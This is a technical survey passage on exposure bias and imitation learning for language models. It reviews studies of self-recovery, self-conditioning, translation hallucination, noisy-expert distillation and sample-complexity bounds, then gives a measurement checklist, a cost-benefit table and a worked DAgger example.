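He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Arora and colleagues. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of WikiText-103 and gave it a 20-word prompt followed by a longer prefix, which was either real Wikipedia text or the model's own. The model then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations should have been clearly better after Wikipedia prefixes than after the model's own, and the gap should have grown with prefix length.

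The model continued human text only slightly better than its own. For prefixes of 20 to 100 words, automatic scores for quality and diversity were at most 1% better after human text. The ratio of scores after human text to scores after the model's own rose for one diversity measure, from 1.002 at 20 words to 1.010 at 100, but most measures showed no trend. Human raters, who marked continuations from 0 to 5, gave 3.61 for quality after 60-word human prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own. Consistency with the preceding text was about 3% better after human prefixes at every length tested, but some of that gap is unavoidable because it's harder to be consistent with a worse text.

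These scores describe whole continuations, so He and colleagues also ran a word-level test that comes very close to the procedure above. They treated their 16-layer model as the true source of language, generated a training set from it, and trained a 4-layer model on that. Because the source was itself a model, its exact next-word probabilities were available at every prefix. At each position $t$ they computed

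$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta^{\,t}}[D(s)]}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E^{\,t}}[D(s)]},$$

where $D(s)$ is a distance between the two models' predictions that, unlike KL divergence, has an upper limit. A ratio of 1 means that the student does equally well on both kinds of prefix. With one such distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the ratio was 1.019 after 20 words, 1.027 at its highest and 1.009 after 100. With the total variation distance, it never exceeded 1.010.

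The test was sensitive enough to detect damaged prefixes, so insensitivity does not explain why it found nothing. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the human prefixes, the Jensen–Shannon ratio rose to about 1.9. When they replaced 30% of the words with random ones, the automatic quality score dropped by about 10%. The loss of quality shrank the longer they let the model write after a damaged prefix before they started scoring. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from accumulating.

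Text length explains only part of the disagreement with Arora and colleagues. With plain sampling, they measured an excess error of 39% over some 460 tokens. If the excess in the running total grows in proportion to length, the excess at an individual position grows twice as fast, so it should be about 17% by token 100. He and colleagues measured 1% or 2%. The more likely reasons for the gap are the penalty, which in Arora's study lets a few extreme prefixes dominate, and the expert. In the study by He and colleagues, the student learned from samples of the same model that later served as its expert, whereas in Arora's it learned from other text. The study by He and colleagues is therefore the cleaner test of plain sampling, although it stops at 100 words.

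An earlier draft by He and colleagues, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), includes an invented model with serious exposure bias. Texts consist of two letters, and the true first letter is A or B with equal probability. The model picks A 90% of the time, predicts badly after A and perfectly after B. Its average distance from the truth is 0.2 on true prefixes and 0.36 on prefixes it generates, a ratio of 1.8. He and colleagues thought next-token training was unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that predicts better after B probably saw more texts that begin with B and should therefore also pick B more often.

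That argument works when the model's common prefixes are also common in the training data. It doesn't cover prefixes that never appear in the training data, such as "9 8 7 5" in the countdown example.

The ratio also doesn't measure how good the text is. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the prefix and draws every word from a fixed distribution would score a perfect 1. The earlier draft tested ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, and most of its ratios were below 1, meaning it predicted better after its own text than after true text. Yet its developers acknowledged that it wrote worse than an ordinary language model. Ratios below 1 contradict the assumption behind Arora's excess error that a student's loss on its own prefixes can't be lower than its loss on expert prefixes.

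### New prefixes and wrong prefixes

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, doubted that exposure bias is a separate problem. A model with enough capacity can match its training text exactly under teacher forcing, so he argued that its trouble with other prefixes is a failure to generalise. When the proposed fixes work, he thought, it is because training on varied prefixes reduces overfitting.

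To test this, Schmidt trained small recurrent networks on a million sentences from books, holding back a tenth for testing. The plain language model had an average loss per sentence of 47.65 on the training text and 53.01 on the test text. A version that received its own words as input 1% of the time had losses of 48.08 and 52.90. Schmidt's own method, which blends the model's predictions with a reward for words close in meaning to the correct ones, had losses of 48.06 and 52.87. Both methods made the model slightly worse on the training text and slightly better on the test text, as regularisation usually does.

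The improvements are tiny, around 0.2% to 0.3%. The test loss again uses correct prefixes written by people, so it doesn't measure how either model continues its own text. The experiment supports Schmidt's account of what these cures do to the test loss, but it doesn't test whether they also help after the model makes a mistake.

He is right about the countdown students, because a rule and a lookup table generalise differently. But more expert text mainly helps with new correct prefixes, so the distinction between those and prefixes that contain the model's own mistakes still matters in practice.

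A measurement can separate exposure bias from generalisation error by using a third set of prefixes, taken from expert texts that the student has not trained on. The rise in loss from training texts to these new expert texts is generalisation error, and only the further rise from the new expert texts to the student's own texts counts as exposure bias. Without the third set, memorisation of the training data can be mistaken for severe exposure bias.

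### Translations that ignore the source

Translation models can produce text unrelated to the source sentence, even though always having the source should make them less vulnerable to accumulated errors than models doing open-ended writing. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts, IT manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. Two human raters marked a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They marked 1% to 2% of translations as hallucinations on medical text and 33% to 35% on the other kinds of text. For a verse of the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth, one model produced "Do not drive or use machines", which plainly comes from a medicine leaflet.

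Unfamiliar subject matter alone might explain that, so Wang and Sennrich checked how much the models relied on their own earlier words. For source sentences from the unfamiliar domains, they compared the probability of each word in the correct translation with that of each word in a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only at the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, which means that the German text had little influence once a medical sentence was under way.

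On medical source texts, the later words showed a similar pattern, but the model preferred the correct translation much more strongly at the start, so it seldom began a wrong one. A model that recovers badly from mistakes can still do well if it rarely makes the first one, which may be why tests on familiar material find so little exposure bias.

This also explains why widening the beam search produced more hallucinations, even though considering more candidates should lead to better translations. The share of hallucinations rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with 50 candidates. A stock medical sentence has a low probability at first, so a narrow search drops it. A wide search keeps it long enough for its very probable later words to make up for the improbable start.

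Wang and Sennrich then continued training with minimum risk training, in which the model samples several translations of a sentence (four in their experiments), a program scores each against the reference, and training shifts probability towards the better ones. Since the model learns from its own output, the mismatch between training and use goes away. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for a stronger one. Translation scores barely changed on medical text, the familiar domain, so a benchmark from that domain would not have shown the benefit.

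Minimum risk training also changes the goal from predicting the next word to producing a good complete translation, which may explain some of the gain. Even if the whole gain came from reducing exposure bias, about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. Unfamiliar text seems to be the larger cause of hallucinations, and exposure bias seems to make its effects worse.

### Planting mistakes in the history

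The models in these studies are small and old. In a more recent method that applies to any chat model, the experimenter rewrites the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes and then measures the next answer. Length stays the same, and the number of mistakes does not depend on the model's own ability.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task with very simple steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They first tested about seven open models, and all but the smallest were almost perfect at the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

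Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. An earlier mistake therefore did not automatically count again. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

Accuracy might fall over a long conversation because of the model's earlier mistakes or just because of the length. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a completely correct history, the smaller models did worse than on turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy dropped further with each increase in the share of planted mistakes. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

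This does not necessarily contradict self-recovery, because the two studies measured different things. He et al. scored whether 20 words resembled decent Wikipedia prose, while Sinha et al. required an exact number. A model can return to fluent prose after scrambled text without getting any facts right, so models may well recover their grammar faster than their accuracy.

Self-conditioning may not be exposure bias in the strict sense. Under exposure bias, a model fails because its training never covered prefixes like the one it is continuing. But the training data contains plenty of texts with many mistakes, and a text that has had many mistakes so far will probably have more. A model that continues a bad answer sheet with another bad answer may be imitating its training data correctly. Sinha and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they compare the effect to learning from examples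 in the prompt. Whether the model has made an error then depends on whether the expert is the typical author of such a text or, as users want, a competent person who takes over from there.

Planted mistakes may also differ from natural ones. A model's own mistakes tend to be plausible, such as a wrong carry in an addition, whereas random numbers inserted by an experimenter may look like a sign that accuracy doesn't matter. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks that are more realistic, including the web-shopping task WebShop.

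By contrast, when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same whether the history contained no mistakes or only mistakes. They learned to reason this way partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step were still less accurate with more planted mistakes in the history.

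Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have led the models to give less weight to continuing the text in its current style and more to getting the right answer. Or the models may be ignoring their old answers. The reasoning from earlier turns is not in the prompt, and the written reasoning for the new turn did not refer to previous answers. Removing old turns from the prompt also helped the ordinary models, which favours the second explanation. In that case the models are avoiding the bad prefix, and they might still do badly on a task where they cannot ignore their earlier work, such as repairing a program they have already half rewritten.

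A reasoning model has to build on its own text within a single answer. Sinha and colleagues measured how well models do this by asking for the sum of many dictionary entries at once. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested in 2025, handled 2,176 entries with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate were constant and the model repaired no mistakes, that would require at most about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The task is somewhat forgiving, because a model can add the numbers in separate groups that don't depend on one another. The result still shows that a model can write a long stretch of its own reasoning without going off course.

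Only the Qwen3 family was given the planted-error test with reasoning switched on, so applying the result to later models is an extrapolation. The test is easy to repeat because it only requires a way to edit the conversation.

### A checklist of controls

- **Expert.** Use one whose answers are valid at the student's own prefixes. A program that computes the right answer is best, followed by a model that generated the student's training data.
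- **New correct text.** Include expert prefixes that the student has not trained on, of the same length as its own.
- **Length.** Compare a history full of mistakes with an equally long correct one.
- **Decoding.** Report plain sampling at temperature 1 next to the method used in practice, and keep it fixed when comparing models.
- **Penalty.** Give a distance with an upper limit as well as the KL divergence.
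- **Position.** Show the error at each position, since a running total responds late and hides a levelling-off.
- **Sensitivity.** Scramble some prefixes on purpose. If the score doesn't react, a null result means nothing.
- **Source of the mistakes.** Test planted mistakes and the model's own, and decide in advance whether a correction counts as a success.
- **Unfamiliar material.** Repeat the test outside the training domain, where first mistakes are more common.
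- **Training noise.** Measure several neighbouring versions from the same training run.
- **Quality.** Score the finished text too, because a bad model can have a perfect ratio.

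## Deciding whether expert correction is worth its cost

For long texts, the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound seemed to justify paying for an expert to be available throughout training. In 2024, however, Foster and colleagues proved that a fixed set of the expert's finished texts can be enough at any length under three conditions. The total reward for a text must have a fixed range, the student must use the same parameters at every step, and the task must be realizable, meaning that the student's model class contains the expert. They also assume that the expert's behaviour is worth copying as it stands and that the student has all the information the expert has. Whether an interactive expert is worth paying for depends on which of these assumptions fails.

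### Counting texts instead of tokens

Minimising the next-token loss over $n$ training texts selects the policy that makes those $n$ whole texts most probable. Each text counts as one observation, whatever its length.

Foster and colleagues measure the gap between student and expert by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole texts $\tau$:

$$D^2=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P_E(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_\theta(\tau)}\Big)^2 .$$

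It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common.

Take a finite class of $|\Pi|$ policies that includes the expert. Training can select a bad policy only if that policy makes the $n$ texts at least as probable as the expert does. For a policy at squared distance $D^2$, the chance of this is at most $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-nD^2/2}$. (This follows from Markov's inequality, applied to the square root of the ratio of the two probabilities.) Adding up these chances over the whole class shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected policy satisfies

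$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length $T$ does not appear anywhere.

The next step goes from distance to reward. Suppose the expert always gives the same text in reply to a prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that the student departs from that text somewhere. Then $D^2=2-2\sqrt{1-p}$, which is at least $p$. If a whole text can gain or lose at most $R$, and lost reward counts as cost, then

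$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;R\,p\;\le\;R\,D^2 .$$

Foster and colleagues also prove this for environments with randomness, with $4R$ in place of $R$. Errors cannot multiply in this argument because $p$ is the same whether one follows the expert's text and checks the student's choices against it, or follows the student's text and checks it against the expert. The two texts match until the first disagreement, so both checks find a disagreement equally often. Once there is a disagreement, the proof counts the whole text as lost.

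Combining the two steps bounds the lost reward by $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. This bound is numerically useless for a real language model. A billion 16-bit parameters give $\log|\Pi|\approx1.1\times10^{10}$, so keeping the extra failure rate below 10% would take nearly a trillion texts. The bound is useful for showing how the number of texts needed changes with their length. $C$ denotes the logarithm of the number of policies, counted per step if each step has its own parameters.

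| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One grade for the whole text | $C/n$ | $TC/n$ |
| A grade for every token | $TC/n$ | $T^2C/n$ |

Transformers belong in the first column because they share parameters across steps. An interactive expert improves the guarantee in the second column, because DAgger replaces $R$ with the recoverability $u$. But Foster and colleagues point out that virtually all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps, which puts it in the first column.

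### Why the quadratic bound is still correct

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound starts from a given per-step error $\varepsilon$, while the newer result limits the size and pattern of that error after training on $n$ texts.

In the French example, the student departs from the expert only at the first token. Its per-step error is $\varepsilon=p/T$, so the worst-case cost of $T^2\varepsilon$ is $Tp$. At the other extreme, a student may get every token wrong on a rare kind of prompt and none wrong elsewhere. Its per-step error is then $\varepsilon=p$, but the cost is again $Tp$, because the cost of one text is at most $T$. The older calculation multiplied the second student's high $\varepsilon$ by the first student's damage per error, but no single student can have both.

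A fixed error per token can be harmful in long texts. The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than $L_{\text{train}}$, the total divergence on expert prefixes, so a small $L_{\text{train}}$ guarantees a small loss of reward. But a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, and a total that large guarantees nothing for a pass-or-fail task. The number of training texts needed to make the *total* divergence small, however, doesn't grow with length.

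If training counts wrong tokens instead of using the logarithmic loss, and stops slightly short of the minimum, the remaining error can again be amplified by a factor of $T$. With the logarithmic loss, stopping short reduces reward only in proportion to the total shortfall per text.

### What answers from an expert cannot add

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, interactive or not, can beat a loss of order $T/n$ on every problem with a grade per token, even when $u=1$. For example, suppose one prompt in $n$ is of a rare kind, which the expert answers in one of two styles. There is about a 37% chance that none of the $n$ training texts includes this kind of prompt. The student then has to guess the style, and if it guesses wrong, it loses the grade on all $T$ tokens whenever the rare prompt comes up.

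An interactive expert does not help with a rare kind of prompt, because the student's rollouts start from the same mix of prompts and so include that kind just as rarely. Collecting more prompts of that kind would help.

The guarantee weakens if the expert's choices are random, as when a teacher samples its tokens. With one pass-or-fail grade per text, keeping the extra failure rate below 10% takes on the order of $100\,C$ texts instead of $10\,C$, but the number still doesn't depend on text length. With a grade per token, the number of texts needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow as $T^2$, even with interactive methods.

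These results describe the worst case in a large family of problems, and interaction can still help enormously on particular ones. In one of the paper's constructions, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the second can repair any first action. A speaker might similarly choose an opening anecdote by some elaborate taste, but be able to steer from any anecdote to the topic. Training on recorded speeches requires enough examples to learn the taste. DAgger only has to teach the steering, and the number of rollouts it needs does not depend on how complicated the taste is. Foster and colleagues call the construction somewhat contrived, but it illustrates the usual argument for expert correction, which is that learning to repair mistakes may be easier than learning to avoid them.

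### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained students on recordings of neural-network experts, using episodes of 50 to 500 steps. The students had the same architecture as the experts, which guaranteed realizability. One task was Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, and another was Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. Rewards were scaled so that the expert averaged 1. For a given number of episodes, the student's reward fell short of the expert's by about the same amount at every length in Walker2d, and by slightly less for longer episodes in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suspect that longer episodes help because they contain more labelled steps.

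The language task was much less favourable. A small GPT-2 model had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and it scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of training strings fixed, the loss of reward rose with length. (The paper's introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of length, which doesn't match its results section.)

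Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to longer strings needing a more complex expert, which makes $C$ grow with $T$. They show that the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, also grows with length. Both effects were milder in a car-racing task. The explanation is plausible, but such a rough measure can't establish it. If longer tasks usually need more complex policies, as seems likely for proofs and programs, length will usually matter in practice even when it doesn't appear explicitly in the formula.

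### A student too small for its expert

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the misspecified case, in which the student cannot represent the expert exactly. This includes any small model that learns from a much larger one. Next-token training may then fail to select the best policy the student can represent.

In an invented example, the policy class contains just two policies, a patchy student and a careless student. The patchy student reproduces the expert's text exactly on 999 of 1,000 prompts, and on the remaining prompt it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of 1%. The careless student gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of 99.7% on every prompt. The average loss per token is $0.001\times\ln100\approx0.0046$ for the patchy student and $-\ln0.997\approx0.0030$ for the careless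 one, so next-token training selects the careless student.

For texts of 10 tokens this hardly matters, since the careless student reproduces 97% of them. At 1,000 tokens it reproduces 5%, while the patchy student reproduces 99.9% at any length. Summing token losses counts each of the patchy student's thousand bad tokens separately, although they are all in one text that was already wrong after the first.

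Rohatgi and colleagues express this as an approximation factor $C_{\text{apx}}$. With unlimited data, the selected policy satisfies

$$D^2(\text{selected policy})\;\le\;C_{\text{apx}}\cdot D^2(\text{best policy in the class}).$$

In the example with 1,000 tokens, the careless student's squared distance is almost 800 times the patchy student's. In general, the factor for next-token training grows about as $T\log W$, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and a student's. If a student can give zero probability to a token the expert uses, the factor has no finite bound.

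The data contain enough information to do better. The $\rho$-estimator compares whole texts and replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so one very bad text can't outweigh all the others. Its factor stays constant as $T$ grows, but it has to search over pairs of competing policies, which is impractical for large models. If the teacher's probabilities are available, mixing a little of them into the student's during training removes the dependence on $W$ but leaves the factor of about $T$.

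That remaining factor is the barrier in the paper's title. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that fits the policy one step at a time, using the expert's behaviour only up to that step, can avoid a factor of order $T$ in the worst case. The proof also covers Forward, an early interactive algorithm that trains a separate policy for each step. The result has limited practical significance, though, because the best policy in their construction has a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$. At $T=30$, the proof therefore guarantees an error of the order of three in a hundred million. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a separate result rules out any efficient algorithm with a much smaller factor, at least for learners that see only sampled texts.

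Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can get past the barrier, so advocates of expert correction go too far when they say that theory supports interaction whenever the student is too small. In the example, interaction would not change the choice if both students gave the expert's preferred tokens the same probabilities on their own prefixes as on the expert's, because adding up token losses would still favour the careless student. Interaction would have to help by teaching recovery, so that a wrong token no longer ruined the rest of the text.

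### An expert that makes slips

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own text, often beats training on the teacher's text even when both models have the same architecture. A lack of capacity is then an unlikely reason. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose noise as the explanation. In their model, the available expert is a mixture,

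$$\pi_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi_E+\eta\,\nu ,$$

where $\pi_E$ is a clean expert, $\nu$ is a source of slips and $\eta$ is the chance of drawing from it at each token. The student should do as well as the clean expert, although it only ever observes the noisy one.

Suppose two candidate experts write the same long proof except for the last token, and any earlier slip makes the rest of the proof meaningless. A recorded proof helps tell them apart only if it contains no slip. If the expert slips on each of $T$ tokens independently with probability $\eta$, a proof has no slip with probability $(1-\eta)^T$, which is about one in 23,000 for $T=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$. A student that already knows the shared part can write it without slips and ask the noisy expert for the last token, and the answer is free of noise 99% of the time.

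Sriraman and colleagues prove that this difference holds in general. Let $\Delta$ be the target squared Hellinger distance between the student and the clean expert. The table gives the factors from their bounds for $T=1{,}000$, omitting constants. The number of texts is the factor times $C/\Delta$ for a deterministic expert and $C/\Delta^2$ for an arbitrary one.

| Noise per token | Deterministic expert, offline | Deterministic expert, online | Arbitrary expert, offline | Arbitrary expert, online |
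|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7 | about 1 | 1,700 | 1 million |
| 0.5% | 150 | about 1 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 23,000 | about 1 | 2.3 million | 1 million |
| 2% | $6\times10^{8}$ | about 1 | $3\times10^{10}$ | 1 million |

The offline factor for a deterministic expert is essentially $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. The online factor for an arbitrary expert is essentially $T^2$, which is polynomial but large. So for an arbitrary expert, the guarantee is better for recorded texts when noise is below about 0.9%, and better for interaction when noise is above that.

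The smaller offline factors, such as 23,000 at 1% noise, also apply to some random experts, provided that $\nu$ never makes a token much more likely than the policies that use it do. The online factor is a million, so for these experts recorded texts have the better guarantee at 1% noise and interaction has the better one at 2%. The real online requirement may be lower, because its best lower bound grows only with $T$, not $T^2$.

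For a deterministic expert, interaction has the better guarantee at every noise level in the table. The online bound there is proportional to

$$\frac{C}{\Delta\,\big(1-\alpha(1+\rho)\big)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is an upper limit on $\eta$ and $\rho$ is the highest probability that $\nu$ gives to any single token. Length does not enter, and the learner need not know $\eta$ or $\nu$. But the slips must be spread over many different tokens, as typos are. If the expert makes the same mistake more than half the time, no amount of questioning will show that it is a mistake.

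### Greedy rollouts with a noisy teacher

The algorithm in Sriraman's proofs keeps a weight for every policy in the class, which is impossible for a neural network. Their experiments use a simpler objective, called NAIL-F:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{greedy}(\pi_\theta)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi_\eta(a\mid s_t)\log\frac{\pi_\eta(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}\right].$$

The student writes a text by greedy decoding, and training then pulls the student's full next-token distribution towards the noisy teacher's at each prefix $s_t$ of that text. A second version, NAIL-R, averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's. The one difference that matters in standard on-policy distillation is that the student's text is sampled instead of decoded greedily.

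In the first test, the model added 31 digits and wrote the running total modulo 7 after each one. The noisy expert replaced each total with a random digit from 0 to 6 with probability 0.2. Since the random digit is sometimes right, each total was correct with probability $0.8+0.2/7\approx0.83$, and about 0.3% of recorded solutions were correct throughout. A student that matched the noisy expert perfectly would solve the same 0.3% of problems by sampling but all of them by greedy decoding, because the right digit is always the most probable.

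Offline training learned fastest with the clean expert. With the noisy expert, both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, while offline training and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful even after three million solutions.

The design of this task favours greedy rollouts. Once a recorded solution or the student's own text contained a wrong total, the expert answered at random. A sampled rollout soon contains a wrong total, which makes the expert's later advice worthless. Sampled rollouts might have done much better with an expert that could recover from a wrong total. Noise also didn't always hurt offline training. In some shorter or less noisy versions of the task, the student learned faster offline from slightly noisy solutions than from clean ones, perhaps because the noisy solutions exposed it to some unusual prefixes.

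For a more natural test, Sriraman and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The teacher and student were Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 270 million parameters, and all methods trained on the same 400,000 problems from another collection. With sampling at temperature 1, the teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems, while the student started at 9.09%. Every online method clearly beat offline training, and the best two reached about 40%.

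This result is encouraging for interaction, but it doesn't isolate a cause. The student was probably too small to represent the teacher, and the supposedly clean teacher solved only 53.64% of the training problems correctly, so its recorded solutions contained many errors too.

The noisy version used the same teacher at temperature 4, where it solved nothing and often produced random characters. Offline training and standard on-policy distillation failed completely. According to the paper's main text, only NAIL-R still worked, but according to its appendix, both NAIL versions rose above the student's initial 9.09%. This is more a demonstration than a realistic case, since anyone with access to the teacher could turn the temperature down. NAIL can still work here because a higher temperature doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so on a sensible prefix the right token is still the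 teacher's most probable one.

Filtering often takes less work than interaction when a program can check the recorded texts. At temperature 1, keeping only the correct solutions would have discarded a little under half of the teacher's solutions. But checking final answers isn't always enough. In the digit task, a solution that has gone wrong still ends on the right digit one time in seven, so only about 2% of the solutions with a correct final answer would be correct throughout. The filter for that task would have to check every running total.

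### When the expert knows something the text does not show

A biographer who writes "born in 1931" has looked up the year, so the statement is good evidence about the person. A student trained on biographies may produce the same words as a guess and then continue as if the year were an established fact, even though the words are evidence only of what it guessed.

Rohatgi and colleagues list this kind of hidden information as a source of misspecification and cite *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. Ortega and colleagues analysed the problem for sequence models in 2021 and called the false inferences "delusions".

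An invented example shows the size of the effect. One of two servers, A or B, has failed, each with equal probability. The expert technician knows which, and at each step restarts the failed server with probability 0.9 and the other one with probability 0.1. The written record shows only the restarts. A student that has learned these records perfectly restarts A at the first step half the time. If an expert had restarted A, the chance that A had failed would be 90%, so the student then restarts A again with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If an expert had restarted A twice, the chance would be almost 99%. When the student does so, the chance is still 50%, because its own restarts give it no information about which server failed.

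New evidence then has too little effect. Suppose a log entry appears after the first restart. Such entries point to the failed server 70% of the time, and this one points to B. The chance that A has failed should now be 30%, but the student multiplies odds of 9 to 1 for A by 3 to 7 and arrives at 79%.

The measurements that detect exposure bias can miss this problem entirely. Without log entries, the student's records have exactly the same distribution as the expert's, so the generation loss is zero, but the student still favours the wrong server half the time. A student that imitates the expert's text perfectly is guaranteed to match the expert's success only if success depends only on the text.

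Expert correction removes the false inference. When the technician labels the student's own records, the label after "restart A" is A in half the cases and B in the rest. Training on these labels teaches the student that its earlier choice carries no information. After the log entry that points to B, the technician chooses B with probability $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, whereas the student had given B a probability of about 0.26.

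But the student still has no information about which server has failed, and the technician's labels won't teach it to find out. The technician already knows the answer and has no reason to open a log, so "check the log" never appears as a label. Where possible, it is simpler to put the missing fact in the prompt or to use an expert that has only the information the student has. A teacher model given the same prompt as the student has no hidden information in this sense, whereas human authors nearly always do.

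### Choosing between recordings and an expert on call

The bounds don't account for the reuse of recorded texts. One collection can train any number of students, while an expert's answers at one student's prefixes become less useful as soon as that student changes. Interactive training also takes longer. In Sriraman and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, an online run took about 24 hours and an offline run about 3, although they attribute much of the difference to their hardware and a simple implementation.

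If an interactive text costs eight times as much as a recorded one, interaction is worth its cost only if it reduces the number of texts needed by more than a factor of eight or reaches a quality that recordings can't. For a deterministic expert and texts of $T = 1{,}000$ tokens, the factor $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ passes eight when the noise level $\eta$ is just over 0.2% per token. This is a rough guide at best because the constants are unknown.

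A cheap trial can show which situation applies. The student is trained on a set of recorded texts, then on twice as many, then on four times as many. In the realizable case with a clean, deterministic expert, the gap between the student's failure rate and the expert's should roughly halve with each doubling, and more recordings are then worth buying. With a random expert, the gap should shrink by about 30% each time. If the student's failure rate levels off well above the expert's, more recordings of the same kind won't help. Testing a larger student or filtered recordings can then show whether capacity or noise is responsible. If neither is affordable, interaction is worth testing.

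| Condition | Expected gain from expert correction | Cost and cheaper alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean expert, student can represent it, one grade per text | No improvement in the worst case; possible gains where repairs are easier to learn than the original choices | An expert on call for an uncertain return; buy more recordings first |
| Failures come from rare prompts | Little, because rollouts rarely reach those prompts either | Collect more prompts of that kind |
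| Student too small for the expert | Clear gains on GSM8K, but no proof that interaction overcomes the factor of $T$ | New rollouts and teacher answers in every round; try a larger student |
| Noisy expert, short texts or very few slips | Small | Filter the recordings or add more of them |
| Noisy expert, long texts, one right answer per step | Potentially enormous, since the offline requirement grows exponentially with length | The expert must give useful answers at the student's prefixes; use greedy or nearly greedy rollouts |
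| Noisy expert, long texts, many acceptable answers | Depends on the noise; at 1,000 tokens the general guarantees cross near 1% per token | Up to $T^2$ times as many rollouts as with a clean, deterministic expert |
| Expert has information the student lacks | Removes false inferences from the student's own actions, but does not teach it to seek the information | The expert must know the hidden fact for every rollout; put the fact in the prompt if possible |
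| Expert gives poor advice after a mistake | None, or harm | Improve the expert or keep rollouts close to its own text |

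## Running the DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a loop of expert correction and ordinary supervised learning. Each new student trains on all the labels collected so far.

### The algorithm line by line

The dataset $\mathcal D$ starts empty. Whoever runs the algorithm chooses a number of rounds $N$ and a mixing rate $\beta_i$ for each round. Round $i$ has four steps.

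1. Generate texts with a mixture of expert and student, $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi_E+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. Each token comes from the expert with probability $\beta_i$ and from the current student $\hat\pi_i$ otherwise.
2. Ask the expert which token it would choose at every prefix in these texts, no matter who wrote the token that followed.
3. Add these pairs of prefix and expert token to $\mathcal D$, and keep everything already there.
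4. Train the next student, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $\mathcal D$.

After the last round, keep the student that does best in validation.

The mixing rate affects only which prefixes occur. If the student writes "5" where the expert would have written "6", the text continues from the 5, but the dataset records the 6 as the label. Ross and colleagues typically set $\beta_1=1$, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning and needs no initial student. Validation has to use texts the students write, because the loss on expert texts could not distinguish the two countdown students.

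### Three rounds of the countdown

In the countdown example, the student with the lookup table guesses at any prefix it has not seen. The prompt is "9" and the text ends at 1. The expert always subtracts one from the last digit, even after a mistake. The right answer after a mistake is harder to determine in real text.

The table follows one text per round, with mixing rates of 1, 0.5 and 0. In rounds 2 and 3, it shows a text in which the student slips after "9 8 7". At a slip rate of 2%, this slip occurs in about one text in 100 when the student writes half the tokens and one in 50 when it writes them all. Every filled cell adds one row, the prefix and the expert's label, to the dataset.

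| Prefix | Expert's label | Round 1, β = 1 | Round 2, β = 0.5 | Round 3, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | expert writes 8 | expert writes 8 | student writes 8 |
| 9 8 | 7 | expert writes 7 | student writes 7 | student writes 7 |
| 9 8 7 | 6 | expert writes 6 | student writes 5 | student writes 5 |
| 9 8 7 6 | 5 | expert writes 5 | – | – |
| 9 8 7 6 5 | 4 | expert writes 4 | – | – |
| 9 8 7 6 5 4 | 3 | expert writes 3 | – | – |
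| 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 | 2 | expert writes 2 | – | – |
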